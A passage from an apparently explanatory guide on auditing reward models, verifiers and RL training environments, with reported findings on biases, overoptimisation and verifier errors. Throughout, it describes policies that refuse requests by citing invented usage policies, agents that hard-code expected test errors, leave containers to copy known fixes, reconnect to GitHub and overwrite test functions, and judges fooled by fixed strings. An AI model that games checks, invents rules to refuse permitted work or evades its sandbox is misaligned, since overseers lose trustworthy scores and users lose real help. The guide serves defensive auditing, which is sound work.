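| Agreement | The same facts, with and without praise for the user's opinion | Praise raises the score |
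| Confidence | The same answer, stated flatly or with "I'm not entirely sure" | A confident wrong answer beats a hedged right one |
| Refusal | A helpful answer and a polite refusal, for harmless and harmful requests | Refusal wins on harmless requests, or loses on harmful ones |

These pairs are hard to write because a language model asked to add jargon may also fix the grammar or drop a detail. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by rewriting each answer twice. The first rewrite added the feature, and the second removed it again. They then compared the two rewrites, so that the rewriter's typical changes appeared in both.

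The tests used 100 questions for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The tests covered four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. Across all the features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

The human votes matter because a strong preference is not always a fault. The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs. Comparing average rates isn't enough, because the reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did but disagreed with them on about 40% of individual pairs.

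Bharadwaj and colleagues also traced some of these preferences to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that the reward models seem to have exaggerated.

Attempts to remove a bias can reverse it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems with short correct answers, long correct answers and wrong answers. An older model rewarded length. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that bias, penalised length so heavily that a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. The models also penalised hedging, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

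Some of these biases are easy to repair. Fein and colleagues found the direction in the model's activations for length or hedging and subtracted it, which reduced the bias without much loss of accuracy. The method did not work well for flattery or for a preference for particular language models' writing styles. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried retraining on pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. An auditor should therefore rerun every test after a repair, including those for features the repair did not target.

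#### What matched pairs miss

Matched pairs can only test features the auditor thinks of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find more. A model proposes explanations for score differences, and counterfactual tests filter them. Using 50 pairs of answers, the method identified six candidate biases in one reward model, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

A reward model can also pass a matched-pair test and still give higher scores to answers with the feature in practice. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports tests on 1,000 prompts in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote answers with and without a keyword such as "AI". Four public reward models gave lower average scores to the answers with the keyword. But when the same reward models scored answers sampled from a policy biased toward the keyword, the biased answers had the higher average. One likely reason is that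 the biased answers also differed in other ways that raised their scores. The auditor should therefore also score ordinary samples from the policy and check which features go with high scores.

### Searching for the highest- and lowest-scoring responses

A search can find preferences that nobody thought to test. Christian and colleagues asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary as an answer. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2. Scoring every token identifies each model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without sampling error.

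Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one based on Gemma ranked variants of "love" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one based on Llama ranked "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both gave some of their lowest scores to ordinary words for minority groups, including "blacks" and "homosexuals".

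Christian and colleagues suggest that this came from training against harmful content, in which such words appear mostly in rejected answers. They compared the reward models' rankings with 1.8 million choices that people had made on a website between pairs of things and concepts. People ranked "Black people" about 200th of roughly 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The website's users are not a representative sample, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

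The question's framing affects the results, so an auditor should also ask what the worst thing ever is. If a word scores badly under both questions, the reward model penalises it regardless of its meaning. In a search over longer answers, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring responses to both the positive and the negative question.

Scoring every longer answer is infeasible, because there are billions of possible answers even at two tokens. Christian and colleagues instead used a gradient-based search, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. The strings it found were often ungrammatical and full of emoji. Such strings reveal weaknesses in the reward model, but a policy that starts from fluent text may never produce them. To find weaknesses that training could plausibly reach, an auditor can sample a few thousand answers from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning,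 score them, and read the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

### Comparing reward models built on other bases

A reward model starts out as a language model, so the difference between "love" and "freedom" could come from the people who labelled the pairs or from the base model's training text.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten reward models and 54 versions of the question. It used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before any reward training.

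They then trained their own reward models on both base models, with identical preference data and settings. Over training on 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third, and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, about 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. In another developer's models, a gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs, although that developer's training method was designed to preserve more of the base model's abilities.

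If the preference pairs are public, an auditor can use the same design by training a second reward model on the same pairs but a different base. Preferences that change probably came from the base, while those that stay the same probably came from the pairs or from something both bases share. Without the pairs, the auditor can only compare finished reward models, which may differ in their data as well as their base.

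### How far a policy can be optimised against the score

These tests all use fixed answers, but during training the policy can drift away from text that the reward model scores accurately. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled pairs of responses with its scores, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. They could then measure both the score the policy was optimised for and the "true" score from the 6-billion-parameter model.

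The true score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the results:

- picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true score, α reflects how fast it rises at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces the true score. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient in the training objective. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α / (2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, and the gain falls back to zero at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

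Larger reward models and more preference data gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point but did not improve the true score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, so developers who trained no separate reward model can't assume they have avoided it.

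Aouad and colleagues measured how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth was clearly very slow. Their theory also implies that the useful distance from the starting policy grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. They tested the result by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, but have not yet tested it by training a policy or by using human preferences.

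An auditor can draw a version of this curve without any training. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor samples 1,000 answers from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning and uses the released reward model to pick the best from groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. People then rate the chosen answers without seeing the scores. If the ratings fall as the groups get larger, the reward model is unreliable at high scores. The score at which ratings start to fall is a better guide for reinforcement learning than the KL distance. For best-of-n, that distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers, but it isn't a safe limit for reinforcement learning, which moves much further in KL for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues found the two methods more alike when they compared true scores at equal reward-model scores.

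### When the reward model writes a judgment

A generative reward model needs the same tests, with several changes. Its judgment usually involves random sampling, so the auditor should score each answer several times and report the spread. If the model compares two answers at once, the auditor should run each pair in both orders. A score from 0 to 9 is not on the Bradley–Terry scale, so a difference of 0.8 no longer implies a 69% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. The auditor should run every test with the developer's prompt and rubric.

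Exhaustive search also becomes compute-intensive. If each judgment runs to 4,000 tokens, scoring 128,000 one-token answers means generating about half a billion tokens. The written reasons in these judgments can suggest features to test, but a stated reason may not be what moved the score, so the auditor still needs matched pairs.

The risk of over-optimisation also changes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for people and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. After this training, the two kinds differed much less in how well they agreed with the large model on a fixed test set.

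Policies trained against the direct judges followed the familiar pattern, with rising scores from the judge and falling scores from the large model. Policies trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with both, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. One small policy used this strategy to win about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

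The large model's prompt already included a rule meant to stop such tricks. An auditor checking for over-optimisation therefore can't safely replace human readers with a second language model, even a stronger one. The refusal test for a generative reward model should also include refusals that cite an invented rule and answers that contain self-praise.

### Whether a quirk reaches the policy

Even if all of these findings are correct, they may reveal little about the trained model. The policy may never produce the odd answers that a search turns up. A KL penalty or a short training run may stop it before it learns the quirk, and other rewards may outweigh the reward model. Malik and colleagues also got similar policies from quite different reward models, which suggests that many of the differences have little effect on the policy, at least on standard benchmarks. *Reward Models Inherit Value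 Biases from Pretraining* does not settle the matter, because it measures reward models and base models without training a policy on the rewards.

A reward model's quirk affects training only if the policy's answers vary in the relevant feature. Suppose four answers to a prompt are equally good and padding adds 0.8 to the score. If all four contain padding, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. If only two do, those two get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, these advantages would be the same if padding added only 0.08. A small quirk can therefore have a large effect on prompts where the answers are otherwise tied, although real answers usually differ in other ways that reduce the effect.

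One well-documented quirk that did reach the policy was unintended, unlike the hidden objectives that researchers plant to test auditors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. One reward, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same tasks without them in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI's staff checked. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

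The habit also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. A later model, GPT-5.5, never launched with the personality but used the words even more, and OpenAI found many examples of them in the model's fine-tuning data. An auditor who examined only the latest reward model could therefore miss that an earlier one had created the habit.

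An auditor who finds a quirk in a released reward model needs four more pieces of evidence to connect it to the policy's behavior. Samples from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning show whether the favored feature varied among answers to the same prompt. The reward weights and logged rollouts show whether answers with the feature received more total reward. Comparing the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning shows whether the feature became more common. The most direct test is to repeat the training with the quirk removed from the reward, which may be affordable only on a smaller model.

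## Measuring the errors of a released verifier

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false accept rewards a wrong output, and a false reject withholds the reward from a right one. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives. An auditor who has the verifier's code, or its weights and prompt if it is a model judge, can measure both error rates by running it on outputs already labelled right or wrong. How these rates affect training depends on how often the policy is right.

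### Small error rates and hard tasks

Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, and a policy that is right 20% of the time makes 10,000 attempts. The verifier rewards 1,800 of the 2,000 right answers and 400 of the 8,000 wrong ones, so 18% of the rewarded answers are wrong. That share grows quickly as the tasks get harder:

| How often the policy is right | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Wrong share of rewarded answers |
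|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 73% |

For a policy that is right with probability p, a false-accept rate a and a false-reject rate r, the wrong share is

(1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + p(1 − r))

The same verifier does worse on hard tasks because more of the answers it checks are wrong and fewer are right. When only 2% of answers are correct, 73% of the answers it accepts are wrong, almost entirely because of false accepts. Removing every false reject would lower that share only to 71%, while cutting the false accept rate from 5% to 1% would lower it to 35%.

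The table assumes that error rates stay the same as tasks get harder, which is probably too generous. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a verifier without reference answers that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. GRPO also gives more weight to a false accept on a hard prompt. In a group of eight answers, a wrong answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one rewarded and 0.58 if it is one of six rewarded.

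### Answer matchers and format checks

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference rarely accept wrong answers, but they often reject right ones. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, at least 99% of the maths answers that these programs accepted were right, but the programs rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the reason for rejecting them was usually a difference in language, formatting or notation.

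Settings matter as much as the choice of software. Four configurations of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. An auditor can repeat this test with little effort by writing each reference answer in several equivalent forms, such as 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4, and counting the rejections. The test should also include near misses, because one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

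Format and instruction checks test a surface property of the output, so they can accept bad outputs and reject good ones. A check for exactly three bullet points would accept three empty ones, and might reject three good ones that start with a dash instead of an asterisk. In one logic benchmark, the task was to find the rule behind a set of labels, but the checker tested only whether the model labelled the examples correctly. Models listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks.

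False rejects can also teach the policy odd habits. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models still improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with an accurate verifier. An auditor who sees an odd habit in a released model should therefore check what the verifier rejected as well as what it accepted.

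### Unit tests

A test suite checks only the cases its writers included, so wrong code can pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this happens. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches that would still pass the tests, then ran each patch in the task's own container. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%) from SWE-bench Verified. On R2E-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding agents, at least one passed on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result (25%).

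Both samples are small, so even if the tasks were drawn at random, the true rates could be anywhere from about 18% to 42% and from 10% to 50%. The SWE-bench tasks also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 code repositories. On the other hand, the attack used only one model and cost about $6 for SWE-bench Verified. Allowing three rounds of attempts instead of one raised the count from 9 tasks to 14, so a more persistent attacker would probably find more.

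A test suite that accepts a wrong patch does harm only if policies write such patches. Rajan compared 134 published sets of results on SWE-bench Verified and found that models' pass rates were 14 percentage points higher on the weakly tested tasks than on the others, after adjusting for human ratings of difficulty. Some of that gap may come from wrong patches that passed, and some from differences in difficulty that the ratings missed. Rajan did not check the models' patches one by one, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

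OpenAI found the opposite fault in the same benchmark, which is that some tests reject working solutions. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported that at least 59.4% of audited tasks had such tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, and chose them because models often failed them, so faulty tests were likely to be overrepresented. The finding covers about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty, but the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 35.5% of the audited tasks required function names that the prompt never mentioned, and 18.8% tested for features that nobody had requested.

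Adding tests to make a verifier reject wrong patches can also make it reject correct ones. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of 105 failed on the reference fix. A judge model had approved many of these tests because it reasoned about what they would check and never ran them. Running every new test on the reference fix, and asking for another when one failed, repaired 9 of 11 weak tasks for $3.60. This check can still miss tests that reject other valid fixes.

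### Judges

Judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's review measured 33.6% false accepts and 16.2% false rejects for a language-model verifier, while a rule-based checker had no false accepts and 10.4% false rejects. There are exceptions, such as a maths reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

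Judges sometimes accept outputs that don't attempt an answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave seven judges 14 fixed strings in place of answers to 471 maths problems. One judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. A smaller judge, xVerify-0.5B-I, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this weakness. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B scored higher on a standard test than the model it was fine-tuned from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" far more often (63% against 13%).

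Judges of longer work have subtler weaknesses. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, reports that an agent trained with the benchmark's verifier as a reward learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls, until the judge could no longer assess them properly and accepted wrong results. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that judges of mathematical proofs often reward style or procedure more than valid mathematics.

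The Chinese developer MiniMax trained its M2 models to write proofs, using a single judge with a rubric as the reward, and scores rose steadily. *MaxProof*, MiniMax's blog post on the work, compares the training scores with those of an independent scorer. The share of proofs that scored at least 0.7 in training but at most 0.3 with the independent scorer rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%. MiniMax calls this a false-positive rate, but it is a share of all proofs, so the rate among wrong proofs would have been higher. The proofs also nearly tripled in length, and the share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%.

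A check by a human expert found worse results. According to *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about MiniMax's technical report, the expert read 30 proofs with an average training score of 0.99 and found only 17% correct and a third plainly wrong. About half were somewhere in between. The estimate is rough, but if these proofs were typical of the top-scoring ones, the true share of correct proofs among them is unlikely to be much above a third. Because the sample included only top-scoring proofs, it shows how far to trust a high score but not how often the judge errs overall.

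That technical report, *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes a replacement verifier for the next models, designed above all to keep false accepts low. It rejects obviously abnormal outputs by rule, rewrites each proof in a standard format, scores it with three differently configured judges and keeps the lowest score. If each judge independently accepted 10% of bad proofs and rejected 10% of good ones, the three together would accept only 0.1% of the bad proofs but reject 27% of the good ones. MiniMax accepted more false rejects in return for fewer false accepts. False accepts fall by less when judges tend to make the same mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

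### Running the audit

The auditor needs outputs from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, from the final model and from a few unrelated models, since a verifier may catch some models' mistakes more reliably than others'. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) built a test set of this kind for judges of code. They sampled 50 solutions per problem from eight models and labelled each one by running it. Separate parts of the set contain solutions from stronger models, wrong solutions that pass 70% to 90% of the tests, and code altered to mislead a judge.

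Someone then has to label the outputs without seeing the verifier's decisions. Labelling everything is rarely affordable, so the auditor can take random samples of the accepted and the rejected outputs and scale up. Suppose that, for the policy that is right 20% of the time, the verifier accepts 2,200 of 10,000 outputs, and the auditor labels 200 accepted and 200 rejected ones:

- 36 of the accepted sample are wrong, which scales to 396 false accepts.
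- 5 of the rejected sample are right, which scales to 195 false rejects.

About 2,000 of the outputs are therefore right and 8,000 wrong, which gives a false-accept rate of 5% and a false-reject rate of 10%. The false-reject rate is based on only five outputs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. The auditor should label more of the rejected outputs before relying on this rate. A verifier can work well on easy tasks and poorly on hard ones, so the auditor should also report the results by difficulty.

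A stricter verifier, such as a longer test suite for code or a panel of stronger judges for proofs, can do much of the labelling, but it also makes errors. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's review, the original tests for a set of short programming problems accepted 15.3% of samples that an extended suite rejected, but only about half of those samples turned out to be wrong. A person should therefore read a sample of the cases where the two verifiers disagree.

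An auditor who has one known-good output can also make new test cases by changing it. *Gaia2* starts from a correct sequence of actions, makes some changes that should keep it correct and others that should break it, and checks that the verifier accepts the first kind and rejects the second.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a testbed that systematically compares exploitable verifiers with a stricter one. It has about 750 coding problems, 26 kinds of exploit with an exploitable verifier for each, and a single secure verifier. One exploitable verifier computes the expected output from the same inputs that it passes to the submitted code, so the code can replace those inputs with a case with a known answer. The reward gap is the exploitable verifier's reward minus the secure verifier's reward for the same output. This gap also appears when the weaker tests miss a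 bug in an honest attempt, and such attempts made up many of the apparent hacks in EleutherAI's runs. An auditor who builds a secure counterpart for a released verifier will need to read the code to tell exploits from honest mistakes.

EleutherAI's results also show why one policy is not enough to measure a verifier's errors. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model used the other 13 kinds without being asked in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. Yet when told to look for exploits, both succeeded about 35% of the time.

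The audit should cover outputs from late in training because the policy's mistakes change as it trains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak and a strong judge with a reference panel throughout training. It measures the share of the policy's newly gained rubric points that the panel considered undeserved. On medical questions, this share stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge but grew from 39% to 65% with the weak one. An outsider can approximate this measurement by comparing outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. If the false-accept rate is higher for the final model and the wrong answers that pass look alike, the policy has probably learned to exploit the verifier.

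### Random errors and exploitable errors

Training against imperfect verifiers often works despite these error rates. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of judges, then had three leading models grade the results. One open judge, Gemma 4 26B, cost $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for one of the leading models. Policies trained with Gemma achieved, on average, 95% of the best improvement that any tested judge produced. Plesner and colleagues picked this judge after seeing the results, so another developer could not count on choosing as well in advance.

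They also found that on hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the leading models about equally well, each with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, but training Qwen3 8B with itself as the judge left it worse than before. The overall amount of disagreement is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of training.

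Whether the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn matters more than the error rates. Suppose two verifiers both reject 10% of right answers and accept 5% of wrong ones. The first errs at random, so a right answer has a 90% chance of a reward, any wrong answer has a 5% chance, and training favours right answers on average. This holds even for the policy that is right 2% of the time. Although 73% of its rewarded answers are wrong, no type of wrong answer is more likely to be rewarded than another. The second verifier accepts every answer that opens with a certain phrase, and 5% of wrong answers open that way. An answer with the phrase is always rewarded, while a right answer is rewarded only 90% of the time, so the policy gets the most reward by learning the phrase.

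According to Gupta and Joshi's rule, random errors multiply the training signal by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.85 here. If this factor is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, the policy learns the wrong thing. In one experiment, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. The rule is not a guarantee, since a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

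Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on the same arithmetic task. Random errors mostly delayed learning. To test the other kind, they made the verifier accept any output that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". "Certainly" did less harm because the policy put it in front of mostly sound working, but accuracy stalled once nearly every answer contained the word and earned the reward. With "python", the policy wrote Python-like code that it could not run and made up the result. The rate of false accepts can be low at the start of such a run and near 100% by the end, so a low rate before training is weak evidence that it will stay low.

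*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) reports a similar split on a task where a program can compute the exact score. The policy had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision. The policy learned to cite everything, for example eight features where three mattered. The verifier's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Before training, this verifier had scored the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time. A verifier with heavy random noise did so 31% of the time, but the noise only weakened learning, without teaching the policy to pad its answers. Replications found damage in the same direction, though its size varied.

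For an error to be exploited, the policy must also produce outputs that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which a judge accepts a pattern by the rate at which the starting policy produces it. In each of 12 runs in which exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of them. All 12 runs used problems that the policy solved once or twice in eight tries before training. On easier problems, the policy did not exploit the same flaws.

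This explains how Plesner and colleagues could get good results from judges that make many errors. It also limits what their results show, because they did not test for exploitable biases, and their reference graders were language models that may share the cheap judges' weaknesses. Such a design could miss failures like the invented refusals that Liu and colleagues describe, which fooled both the training judge and the stronger model used to check it.

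An auditor should therefore group false accepts by what they have in common and estimate how often the starting policy produces each kind. It will almost never produce many of them. Lyu and colleagues' base policy produced any of their 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and it exploited nothing in 300 training steps. It began to do so only after they added the patterns to its fine-tuning data. If a developer has published its model's fine-tuning data, that data is a good place to look for patterns that the verifier accepts. Removing them matters beyond the task because reward hacking can lead to broader misbehaviour.

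## Checking a released environment for leaked answers and broken tasks

An accurate verifier can still reward the wrong behaviour if the task starts in the wrong state or the policy can copy the answer from a file left in its container. An auditor can check for these faults in a fixed order, starting with tests that need no language model and almost no compute. A task that fails one of these isn't worth testing further.

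### Whether the task works at all

The auditor builds the container from the published files and checks that the problem in the task description exists there, because sometimes it doesn't. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in the command-line program jq. The container image dated from after the fix, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug with the installed copy. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution.

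Some releases include a program for checking their tasks. In the TMax terminal tasks, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used to train coding agents in *Train What You Deploy*, each task has one checker for the initial state and a hidden one for the final state. An auditor can therefore run the initial-state checker for every task in the collection.

The auditor then scores an empty submission, which should fail, and the reference solution, which should pass. Xiaomi's researchers used a more detailed version of this test on the MiMo-V2.6 coding tasks that had a reference patch. Before the patch, the tests for new behaviour had to fail and the tests for existing behaviour had to pass. After the patch, both sets had to pass.

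They also required the same results in eight reruns, to screen out flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. A test that fails a correct solution one time in four has a 10% chance of passing all eight reruns, but one that fails one time in twenty has a 66% chance, so the reruns miss most mildly flaky tests. These can still distort training. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct but a flaky test fails one, GRPO gives that correct rollout an advantage of −2.65.

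None of this reveals tests that reject other valid solutions. To find those, Xiaomi's researchers had a coding agent attempt each task four times. An auditing agent then compared every attempt with the task description and flagged cases where its judgment differed from the reward.

The number of tasks found to be broken depends heavily on the definition of "broken", as checks of TMax show. Prime Intellect's staff started every sandbox successfully. One count put invalid instances at 6.9%, or roughly 1,000 tasks in a pool of 14,600. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a much stricter filter, which kept about 3,500 of 14,399 environments. The filter used rubrics and GPT-5.4 as a judge to remove faulty tasks, then dropped those that a capable agent could not solve. The 76% it removed therefore includes sound tasks that were too hard for the agent, so that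 figure is not an estimate of how many are broken.

*Tmax* (2026), the paper that introduced the TMax collection, counts 13,565 environments, while *T1* (2026) counts 14,601, so an auditor should record which copy an error rate refers to. According to *T1*, the TMax verifiers return only pass or fail, with no record of individual assertions. When a solution that looks right fails, someone has to work out by hand which assertion it failed.

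### Whether the policy can reach the answer

Many software tasks come from bugs that somebody fixed years ago, so the answer already exists. It may be in the project's Git history (the record of every change to its files) if that history runs past the task's starting point. It may also be in build leftovers, a cache, a newer copy of the same package, or on the public web. In most of the rollouts where Xiaomi's researchers caught the model cheating on repair tasks, it had gone outside the container, for example to read a later release of the package or the discussion of the original bug.

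Hidden tests can leak in the same way. One agent in Cursor's runs obtained the test files and hard-coded the error message they expected.

An auditor who has the reference fix can automatically search the container for leaks. The auditor picks a few distinctive lines that the fix adds, confirms that the starting code lacks them, and searches everything the policy's account can read, including stored history and caches. A person needs to check each match briefly, because the same line can occur in unrelated code. Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search would miss a compiled or reworded copy of the fix.

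Network access needs a separate test. The auditor cuts the connection, checks that the task still builds and scores correctly, and confirms that the policy can't restore the connection from inside the environment. The US standards agency NIST cites an evaluation by Scale AI in which models searched the internet for benchmark answers. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of those benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

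Removing later commits from a repository's history may do little to prevent leaks if agents still have network access. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3-Coder-Next describes removing the branches, tags and remote links that agents could use to recover those commits. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, agents tried to reconnect their local copy to GitHub or to download the history again by other means.

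### Whether the policy can alter the score

Countdown-Code deliberately let the policy edit the test file, but developers can create a similar weakness by accident. *Steering RL Training* describes coding tasks in which the test function is defined before the model's code runs in the same program, so the model's code can replace that function with its own. The study presents this flaw as similar to mistakes researchers make when building such environments.

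The safest design scores the work in a sandbox that the policy has never accessed. In one protocol that Li and colleagues describe, the system copies the agent's changes into a clean sandbox and runs the tests there. The policy can still tamper with the tests if the copied changes can include them, so the scorer should restore the test files from its own copy. An auditor can check for this flaw by submitting a wrong solution with an altered test file. If the submission earns any reward above zero, the policy can influence its own score.

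### Whether the score depends on something outside the release

A task that passes every check can fail months later if its score relies on a website, commercial service or judge model that someone else updates. The simplest test is to score a few hundred stored outputs, then score them again some weeks later on another machine and compare the results. If scoring stops when the network is off, it has an external dependency that belongs in the inventory.

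For office-style tasks, Xiaomi's researchers built local imitations of the software that agents had to use and ran the judge on their own servers. For cybersecurity tasks, they rejected language-model judges because the same submission could get different verdicts on different runs. Even so, the Pro run had to restart after step 14 because the grader had become unreachable over the network.

Outsiders who use the released rubrics also need a fixed judge model. A commercial model's name doesn't identify one if the provider can change the model served under that name.

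### The Git history in MiMo's released tasks

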